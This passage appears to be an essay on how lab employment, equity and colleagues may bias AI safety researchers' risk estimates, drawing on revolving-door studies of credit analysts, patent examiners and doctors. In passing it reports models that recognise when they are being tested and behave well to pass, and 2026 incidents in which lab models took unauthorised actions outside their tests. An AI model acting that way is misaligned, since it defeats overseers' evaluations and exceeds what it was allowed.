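The objection applies to this ranking too, because if he cannot observe how much money influences him, he cannot reliably say that it influences him less than his friends do. Still, a participant recalled the same view from an earlier debate, that having all one's friends and colleagues believe something probably compromises judgement more than owning shares does. The participant concluded that safety staff should refuse equity and have an explicit plan for resisting the opinions around them. He said AI pessimists need such a plan too, since they also spend their time with people who agree with them.

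Outsiders could test whether money or colleagues influence staff views more. If money matters most, staff with large shareholdings should change their views more than teammates who hold few or no shares. If colleagues matter most, people should move toward the prevailing opinion at whichever lab they join, in either direction, and move again if they switch labs. The second pattern is easier to check because shareholdings are private.

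Giving shares away may not solve the problem. According to a commenter who helps colleagues at Anthropic plan their donations, the company matches gifts of up to half of an early employee's equity at three to one, and up to a quarter of a later employee's at one to one. Under these terms, an early employee with $10 million in shares could pledge half of them. If the company also paid its match in shares, charities would receive $20 million and she would keep $5 million. If the share price then halved, she would lose $2.5 million and the charities would lose $10 million, whereas without the pledge she would have lost $5 million and the charities nothing. If she values a dollar for those charities more than 25 cents for herself, the pledge increases her stake in the company's success.

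Carlsmith accepted that, in a decision as large as leaving the AI race, an employee with equity could lose a lot of money by choosing safety. He said equity might bias what a person believes or give them a reason to act against their beliefs. He noted that a salary can have similar effects, because someone may avoid making trouble to keep it.

He accepted the equity for now anyway. The amount was too large to turn down casually, partly because he could donate some of it, and he said he also cared about his own freedom and security, his family and funding his own projects. He was unsure what the general rule should be. Paying safety staff the same total entirely in cash would remove this conflict, but simply expecting them to refuse equity would mean a very large pay cut and could push able researchers toward capabilities work. He planned to keep discussing the question and to give up the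 shares if his role or the wider situation made that seem right.

Some participants cared less about whether equity biases a researcher than about how it looks to others. One thought a warning from someone with shares might be more persuasive to colleagues, since the speaker would lose money along with them. The same person did not expect this to work on the public, who tend to dismiss such warnings as self-serving.

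### When a change of mind is justified

Carlsmith expected Anthropic to be a very particular intellectual environment, perhaps an echo chamber, and he thought people easily absorb the views around them. He was glad to have published his main views on AI before he joined. But he refused to promise that he would never learn anything that brought his views closer to his colleagues', because he had no strong reason yet to mistrust his future conclusions.

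Lab staff can study models months before the public sees them, read results that are never published, and see how the company behaves when a safety test goes badly. A good researcher would learn from this. Whether a resulting change of mind is justified depends on how strongly the evidence favours one answer over the other.

A researcher who lowers her estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 30 percent to 15 percent has cut the odds by a factor of about 2.4. To justify that, she needs evidence that is about 2.4 times as likely if things will end well as if they will end badly, such as a successful result from an experiment that would succeed in 80 percent of the good cases and 33 percent of the bad ones. But if the experiment checks whether a model behaves well, and a badly misaligned model would often recognise the test and behave well too, the experiment might succeed in 70 percent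 of the bad cases. Her estimate should then fall only to about 27 percent. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon says that models knowing when they are being tested is "just a daily fact" of working with them. Good behaviour in internal tests is therefore weaker evidence than the people who run them may feel it is.

Inside information can also mislead lab staff by changing what they compare a model with. The reader who worried about applause suggested that lab employees call a new release their "most aligned model to date" partly because the private models they work with are much worse. Outsiders never see those models and compare the release with what they would need to trust it, so the two groups could agree on every fact about its behaviour and still describe it very differently.

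Researchers can also check their judgement by looking at which way their views change. Someone who reasons well should not expect new evidence to move her estimate in a known direction. If she were certain that a year at a lab would lower her estimate of the risk from 30 percent to 15, she should say 15 now. People hired by one lab in the same year may all be right to become less worried, since they see the same results. But if hires at several labs became less worried than comparable outsiders year after year, good news would be an unlikely explanation. Either the labs were biasing them, or outsiders had been consistently too worried and should have allowed for it.

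Confidentiality makes these checks difficult but not always impossible. In a debate about whether interpretability research speeds up AI progress, one participant said he could not discuss current examples "for obvious reasons" and used published ones. These included Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose developers corrected earlier advice about how much text to train a model on. Readers could judge his argument without secret information, but they have only a hire's word when she changes her mind and can't point to published evidence.

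### Scoring forecasts

Gao proposed looking at the errors in lab staff's predictions. In his experience, the median lab employee often underpredicts both capabilities progress and "scary alignment failures". He did not think this was a coincidence. Both errors would make the danger seem smaller or further away.

One reader replied that many people outside the labs underpredict capabilities too. The survey by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this, since the machine learning researchers who answered it in 2019 expected most of the narrower achievements sooner than respondents had in 2016. If people inside and outside the labs make the same error, it can't show how working at a lab affects someone's judgement. There is also some tension between Gao's claim about capabilities and the AI Futures Project's report that several respected company researchers expect AI to automate AI research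 sooner than the group itself does. Those researchers may not be typical employees, or they may be wrong.

His claim about alignment failures is more distinctive, and anyone could test it by asking lab staff and outsiders the same questions on the same day, such as whether a model would break out of a test environment and into another company's systems within a year, or whether a standard safety technique would fail on the next generation of models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that many researchers within the labs were spooked by the incidents of summer 2026, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions outside their tests. That suggests the researchers had not expected the incidents, but forecasts written down in January would have been better evidence of this than their later reactions.

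The Brier score is a common measure for such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the invented example below, forecasters consider ten possible alignment failures, of which five occur.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the five that occurred | Forecast for the five that did not | Average forecast | Brier score |
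|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Lab staff | 60% | 10% | 35% | 0.085 |
| Lab staff, plus 15 points | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.0625 |

The lab staff in the example are both better informed than the outsiders and biased. They score far better because they can tell which failures are likely, but they expected 35 percent of the failures to happen and half did. An outsider could do better than either group by adding 15 percentage points to each of the staff's forecasts. An overall score is not enough to assess the staff's judgement, because it doesn't separate their knowledge from their bias.

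Measuring how working at a lab affects judgement would require the same people to make forecasts before and after joining, alongside others who stayed outside. If someone's score improved after joining but their average forecast became too low, they would have gained information and also acquired a bias. Ten questions would be too few, because luck could easily produce an error of 15 points.

The questions would also need to be chosen carefully. Employees can influence whether their own lab releases a model or publishes a failure, so forecasts about other companies are a fairer test. A trusted third party would have to hold some of the most informative forecasts until the events were public, because they would reveal confidential plans.

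No scoring system can test researchers' judgement on the most important question, because nobody can wait to see how often superintelligence causes extinction. A researcher could predict next year's failures perfectly and still be wrong about systems much smarter than people. The second pressure on Gao's list, the lack of incentive to ask how a working technique might eventually fail, would most harm judgements about those systems.

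### Resignations as a reverse test

Leaving a lab should partly reverse any change that joining it made to a researcher's statements, and the timing could help identify the cause. If she had been holding back, she should sound different within days of leaving, though the exit agreements that some labs used would hide this. If colleagues had influenced her, her views should drift over months as she spends time with other people. If she had learned something real, her estimate should not go back, because she still knows it. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate did not change after he left OpenAI, which is consistent with his having learned something real there, but also with the job never having affected him.

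Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He told the New York Times that he had previously believed general AI to be decades away and was now revising that estimate down. By his own account, his beliefs had changed recently, while he still worked at Google, and leaving let him say so. His earlier public calm was therefore at least partly sincere, and not only a result of his employer restraining his speech.

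Lichtenberg also reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent when he left. Anyone using this figure as a baseline should check it against the original interview, because Hinton has spoken about risk many times since. His example is weak evidence about safety researchers who join labs, because he became known for developing the technology.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority safety should have. Jan Leike, another senior figure, left the same month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His criticism of management doesn't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, so comparing his views on that risk would require separate statements from before and after he left.

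Leike also went on working at a frontier lab. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reports that he joined Anthropic the same month he resigned, to work on supervising AI systems that are hard for humans to check and on automating alignment research, and describes this as similar to his work at OpenAI. This suggests that he objected to OpenAI in particular but still thought the same methods were worth pursuing. Because he moved to another lab, his case can't show what happens when a researcher is no longer under the pressures that labs share.

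Coxon publicly rejected both labs he had worked for. He was not a safety researcher; he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In the thread announcing his resignation, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, lab employees' public statements understate their worry, and studies based on those statements will too.

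He named no one, but some colleagues who stayed supported him, including Evan Hubinger and Joe Benton. Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. Marks's claim counts against the theory that labs gradually calm their staff, but doesn't refute it. Anthropic's founders and early hires may have arrived more worried than later hires, and senior people may also feel safer admitting concern.

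Coxon's views before he left are harder to establish, because the July 2026 letter he signed was mildly worded. His later statements are blunter, but they vary with the question. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN "right now there's no risk of extinction" from current models, and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of the next year. A rater who saw only one of these interviews could place him at either end of the scale, depending on which one it was.

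Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic may be more informative than his resignation. He said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well, and that he heard Anthropic colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time". He resigned after four months there. One would expect this if colleagues shape beliefs, in his case by making him more worried. But the summer's hacking incidents happened during the same four months, and they frightened people who had not changed jobs.

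He probably did not speak out for money. Axios reports that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he still holds OpenAI shares, which would presumably lose value if governments followed his advice. His complaint was about where the pressure to race would lead, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

### People who leave in protest

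Those who resign over safety are, almost by definition, the employees whose worry grew most or who could least tolerate it. Suppose 100 people join a lab believing the risk is 20 percent. Two years later, 90 of them say 15 percent and stay, while 10 say 60 percent and resign. Someone who hears only from those who resigned will conclude that working at the lab tripled people's estimates, while someone who surveys only the remaining staff will conclude that it lowered them. The average across all 100 has barely changed, at 19.5 percent.

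A participant in an EA Forum discussion worried that departures also change the lab through "evaporative cooling", in which the most concerned people feel the most pressure to leave and those who remain are less worried on average. If colleagues do influence beliefs, each wave of resignations would then further reduce the concern of the next group of hires.

Another participant in that discussion, who said they had been a whistleblower at News Corp, warned people against joining a lab to build a career and then finding reasons to stay, because actions change attitudes faster than the reverse. Leaving could also change attitudes, since a person who has given up a prestigious job and a large sum of money has a strong motive to believe that the danger justified it. Journalists will also ask that person about extinction much more often than they ask someone who left to start a company.

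A large audience does not make a resignation more representative. Lichtenberg notes that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's. Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference in views to timing, since public opinion had meanwhile turned against data centres, and to the way attention attracts more attention.

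Many departures attract no attention. Coxon said he had at first decided only to leave. If he had done only that, the public would have learned nothing about his reasons. A fairer reverse test would be to ask everyone who left a lab in a given year the same questions, and to ask them again a year later. That would include people who went to a competitor, returned to a university or wanted a rest.

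## What studies of job moves and industry ties in other professions found

Economists and medical researchers have studied how a new employer, or money from a company, affects professional judgement. They have much better records than anyone has for AI safety. Their main difficulty is separating selection, where people and organisations choose each other because they already agree, from socialisation, where people take on an organisation's views after joining. Either process can produce a workplace where everyone thinks alike. People may also adjust what they say in the hope of getting a job, and studies of credit analysts have tested for this most directly.

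### Credit analysts and their future employers

Rating agencies such as Moody's grade companies on how likely they are to repay their debts. Analysts often leave these agencies to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies to test whether the analysts had been too generous to their future employers. If a company's finances improve, every agency should raise its rating, so a rise at only the departing analyst's agency suggests that the analyst inflated it.

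Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives the average inflation as 0.18 to 0.23 notches, where a notch is one step on the rating scale. The average would be 0.2 if one analyst in five rated their future employer a notch too high and the rest rated theirs correctly.

Cornaggia and colleagues also found no evidence that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies, which makes it less likely that they had simply become more optimistic. The inflated ratings had become less informative when judged against market-based measures of credit quality. This counts against the idea that the analysts were generous because they knew these companies unusually well.

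The study's main weakness is that it can't show why the analysts were generous. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found a similar bias among equity analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. In the year before they joined a company they covered, their forecasts and recommendations favoured it, and they downgraded its competitors. But Lourie told Chicago Booth that a company already knows an interviewee's opinion of it and has little reason to hire someone who isn't bullish. If a company hires whichever analyst likes it most that year, her ratings will look inflated even if she never thought about a job there.

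A similar test for safety researchers would compare what a researcher says about her future employer with what she says about rival labs in the same months. The credit analysts' bias was specific to one company, but a p(doom) estimate usually concerns AI in general, so a researcher's estimate could stay the same while her comments on one lab's safety policy became more favorable. Joe Carlsmith warned in his farewell post that Anthropic might cause a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence against such an effect because he had already accepted the job and no longer needed to impress anyone to get it.

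The comparison between labs could also miss a real effect. A credit analyst has many possible employers, but there are only a few frontier labs. A researcher who would gladly work at any of them has a reason to go easy on them all, so her comments wouldn't favour one lab over another. It would be better to compare her comments with those of researchers who have ruled out working at a lab.

The credit study offers no evidence about socialisation, because analysts stop issuing ratings when they leave the agency. Safety researchers often keep making public statements after joining a lab, so their records could in principle show what happens both before and after a move.

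### Patent examiners and the question of motive

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners. According to Chicago Booth, their data cover more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications between 2001 and 2015. About 1,000 of the examiners left to help companies obtain patents. They had been 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to grant patents, and had granted 10 to 16 percent more to the companies that later hired them.

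To learn more about motive, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had gone to university, assuming that many would like to live there again. Examiners were 10 percent more likely to grant patents to companies near their old university. Wollmann doubts that companies make explicit offers and thinks it more likely that examiners learn from one another to keep their future careers in mind.

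Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found a similar pattern but interpreted it differently. Analysts gave higher ratings to bonds issued by local governments in their home state, and those who had moved away were more lenient than those who still lived there. Kimberly Cornaggia attributes this to happy memories of the place, which would bias even an analyst with no plans to return.

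The same ambiguity would affect any study of safety researchers. A researcher with close friends at a lab may speak well of it because she likes and trusts them, and those friends may later recommend her for a job. She would then have praised the lab before joining it, but not in order to be hired. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need to find people with equally close friends at the lab who had no interest in working there.

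### When employers hire for accuracy

Companies may also want to hire people who have judged them accurately. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at Moody's who had rated 24,406 securities between 2000 and 2009. These securities were loans that investment banks had bundled and sold. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, and Kempf used the size of the corrections to measure each analyst's accuracy. She compared analysts who rated the same type of security at the same time.

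Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 78 percent more likely to be hired by a prestigious bank that sold the kind of securities they rated. Their chance of being hired in a given period was 12.5 percent, compared with about 7 percent otherwise. Optimism about a particular bank's deals also improved an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, but optimism about the market in general did not help. Kempf found evidence that banks reward both skill and favours, though the evidence about favours comes from only about 32 people, the 13 percent of analysts who joined a prestigious bank whose deals they had personally rated.

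In an earlier version of the study, Kempf (2017) explains with a simple model how the prospect of a job could improve an analyst's work. Let e be the effort she puts into her ratings, C(e) the cost of that effort to her, p(e) her chance of being hired, and ΔEU what she gains if a bank hires her. She works harder until the cost of a little more effort equals what it adds to her prospects:

C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU

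Here p′(e) is how much a little more effort raises her chance of being hired. It depends on how well a bank can observe her accuracy. If luck mostly determines how accurate she looks, extra care hardly improves her chances, so even a very attractive job gives her little reason to be careful.

Labs can judge a safety researcher's experiments, but they can't check whether her p(doom) is correct. On this model, the hope of a lab job might lead her to run better experiments without making her more careful about her p(doom). That hope could still affect the p(doom) she states if she thinks the lab prefers a particular answer.

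Kempf also tried to measure the effect of job prospects separately from differences in talent. One method uses analysts who started at Moody's in the same year but rated different types of securities. When one of them leaves for a bank, the others' chances of following rise, although nothing about the securities they rate has changed. She estimated, using this method and a second based on changes in banks' demand for staff, that a one standard deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38 to 44 percent.

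A study could use the same approach with people who entered AI safety through the same MATS cohort, testing whether the others' statements change after one of them joins a lab but before any of the others apply. However, the friend at the lab may also tell the others what she has learned there or reassure them, so their statements could change because of her influence rather than their improved job prospects. This is less of a problem at Moody's, where a friend who leaves for a bank probably can't tell an analyst much about the unrelated securities the analyst rates.

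Other studies have found that people who moved to industry had been tougher than their colleagues. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of more than 35,000 banking regulators from 1988 to 2013 and found that regulators were more likely to be tough on the companies they oversaw in the period before leaving for the private sector. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, for private law firms had won harsher settlements than their peers. DeHaan suggests that the lawyers were demonstrating their talent, but adds that they may have chosen the easiest cases to win.

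Severe public criticism of a lab could likewise help a researcher get a job there, especially if it shows that she can find flaws in its models. The prospect of a job could therefore make her sound more worried rather than less. Kempf points out, however, that nobody knows how harsh a regulator or lawyer ought to be, so it is hard to tell whether harshness reflects skill or bias. A researcher's p(doom) is hard to interpret for the same reason, since nobody knows what the right figure is.

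Kempf suggests that the results conflict because the studies cover different people. Studies that look only at people who had dealt directly with their future employer tend to find favouritism, while studies that include everyone who moved to industry tend to find that employers reward skill. In her data, analysts were almost four times as likely to be hired soon by a bank whose products they were not rating as by one whose products they were rating. For safety researchers, this suggests separating people who evaluated a lab's models or policies before joining it, among whom favouritism is more likely, from people whose earlier work had nothing to do with any particular company.

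*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that rules on former market regulators' job moves should depend on which agency they left and what role they took. A study of AI safety researchers that pooled every lab and every kind of safety job might find no average effect because opposite effects cancelled out.

### Doctors who wrote about a heart drug

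In the 1990s, medical researchers disagreed about the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart medicine. In *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined whether authors' positions were related to their ties to drug companies. According to Times Higher Education, the team reviewed 70 articles published between March 1995 and September 1996 and classified their authors as supportive, neutral or critical. Authors' positions were strongly associated with their financial relationships with manufacturers.

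CAUT, an association of Canadian academic staff, calls this one of the most influential studies of how industry sponsorship might compromise researchers' objectivity. But a correlation measured at a single date can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. In the invented example below, companies pay 50 of 100 doctors. In one case, they mostly choose doctors who already support the drug, and nobody changes their mind. In the other, they choose at random, and many of the critics they pay become supporters.

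| | Selection | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters before any payment | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Doctors the companies pay | 40 supporters, 10 critics | 10 supporters, 40 critics |
| Critics who become supporters after a payment | 0 | 30 |
| Supporters among the 50 paid, at the end | 40 | 40 |
| Supporters among the 50 unpaid, at the end | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows are the same in both cases, with 80 percent of the paid doctors supporting the drug compared with 20 percent of the others. A study at one date would have only those two rows, so it couldn't tell the cases apart without knowing the doctors' opinions before the companies paid them. A real correlation could also come from both processes together, or from a third cause, such as companies paying the doctors who know the drug best.

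Surveys that compare lab staff with outsiders have the same limitation. Stelfox's team had an advantage over anyone who tries to classify statements about AI, because the authors it studied were all discussing the safety of the same drugs, and later trials could show which of them had been right.

### Prescribing before and after a payment

Following the same people over time removes part of this ambiguity. In *Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume*, Zezza and Bachhuber (2018) combined a national database of company payments with records of prescriptions filled under Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. They followed two groups of doctors from 2013 to 2015. One group received payments related to opioid painkillers in 2014 and 2015 but not in 2013, and the other received them only in 2015. They matched each group with doctors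 in the same states and specialties who had similar opioid spending in the first year but received no such payments.

In a difference-in-differences analysis, payments to doctors were associated with more opioid prescribing and with more expensive drugs. Each doctor's own earlier prescribing served as the baseline, so payments to doctors who had always prescribed a lot of opioids would not by themselves produce this result.

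Payments could still be linked to increased prescribing without causing it if companies paid doctors whose prescribing was already rising. For example, a doctor who opens a pain clinic in 2014 will write more prescriptions, which gives company representatives more reason to visit her. Doctors who received payments only in 2015 provide a check on this. If their prescribing rose faster than that of unpaid doctors between 2013 and 2014, the payments could not have caused that rise.

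If the paid doctors usually prescribe more than the unpaid ones, matching them on first-year spending may also exaggerate the effect through regression to the mean. The same can happen when an analyst matches lab hires with outsiders on their first p(doom) estimates.

Cost per dose may be better evidence of industry influence than the number of doses, because having more patients in pain would lead a doctor to prescribe more but would not by itself explain why she chose costlier drugs. For safety researchers, a similarly useful measure would be an opinion that matters to the employer but that general news about AI should hardly affect. One candidate is whether a particular lab should keep building frontier models even if its rivals do too. If hires became more favourable to their own lab on this question but not to its competitors, progress in AI would be a poor explanation for the change.

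Even a perfect version of this study would not show whether doctors paid by drug companies had learned something useful or had been swayed by hospitality and sales talk. Causes are even harder to separate for lab hires, who receive a salary, new colleagues and confidential information at the same time. Doctors who take drug company payments also stay in their old workplaces, so the study is better evidence about the influence of money than about the influence of new colleagues.

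### How much data each method needs

Kempf's data contain about 100 ratings per analyst, all on one scale, while a safety researcher may have given only two comparable p(doom) figures. If a single rating has a random error of one notch, the average of 100 independent ratings has an error of about 0.1, and the average of two has an error of about 0.7. A bias of 0.2 notches, roughly what the credit analysts showed, could be detected in the average of 100 ratings but not in the average of two.

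Doctors prescribe often, and a daily dose means much the same thing in two doctors' records. Researchers can check credit ratings against later defaults and prescriptions against patients' medical needs, but they have nothing comparable for checking a p(doom).

Assessments of companies' safety practices would be more like credit ratings. The Future of Life Institute's index grades several AI companies on the same criteria. With each reviewer's grades, an analyst could follow Cornaggia and colleagues by waiting until a reviewer joined one of the companies, then checking whether that reviewer had graded it more generously than the other reviewers had. This would require enough reviewers to take jobs at companies they had graded, and it would measure bias towards a future employer rather than changes in beliefs about catastrophe.
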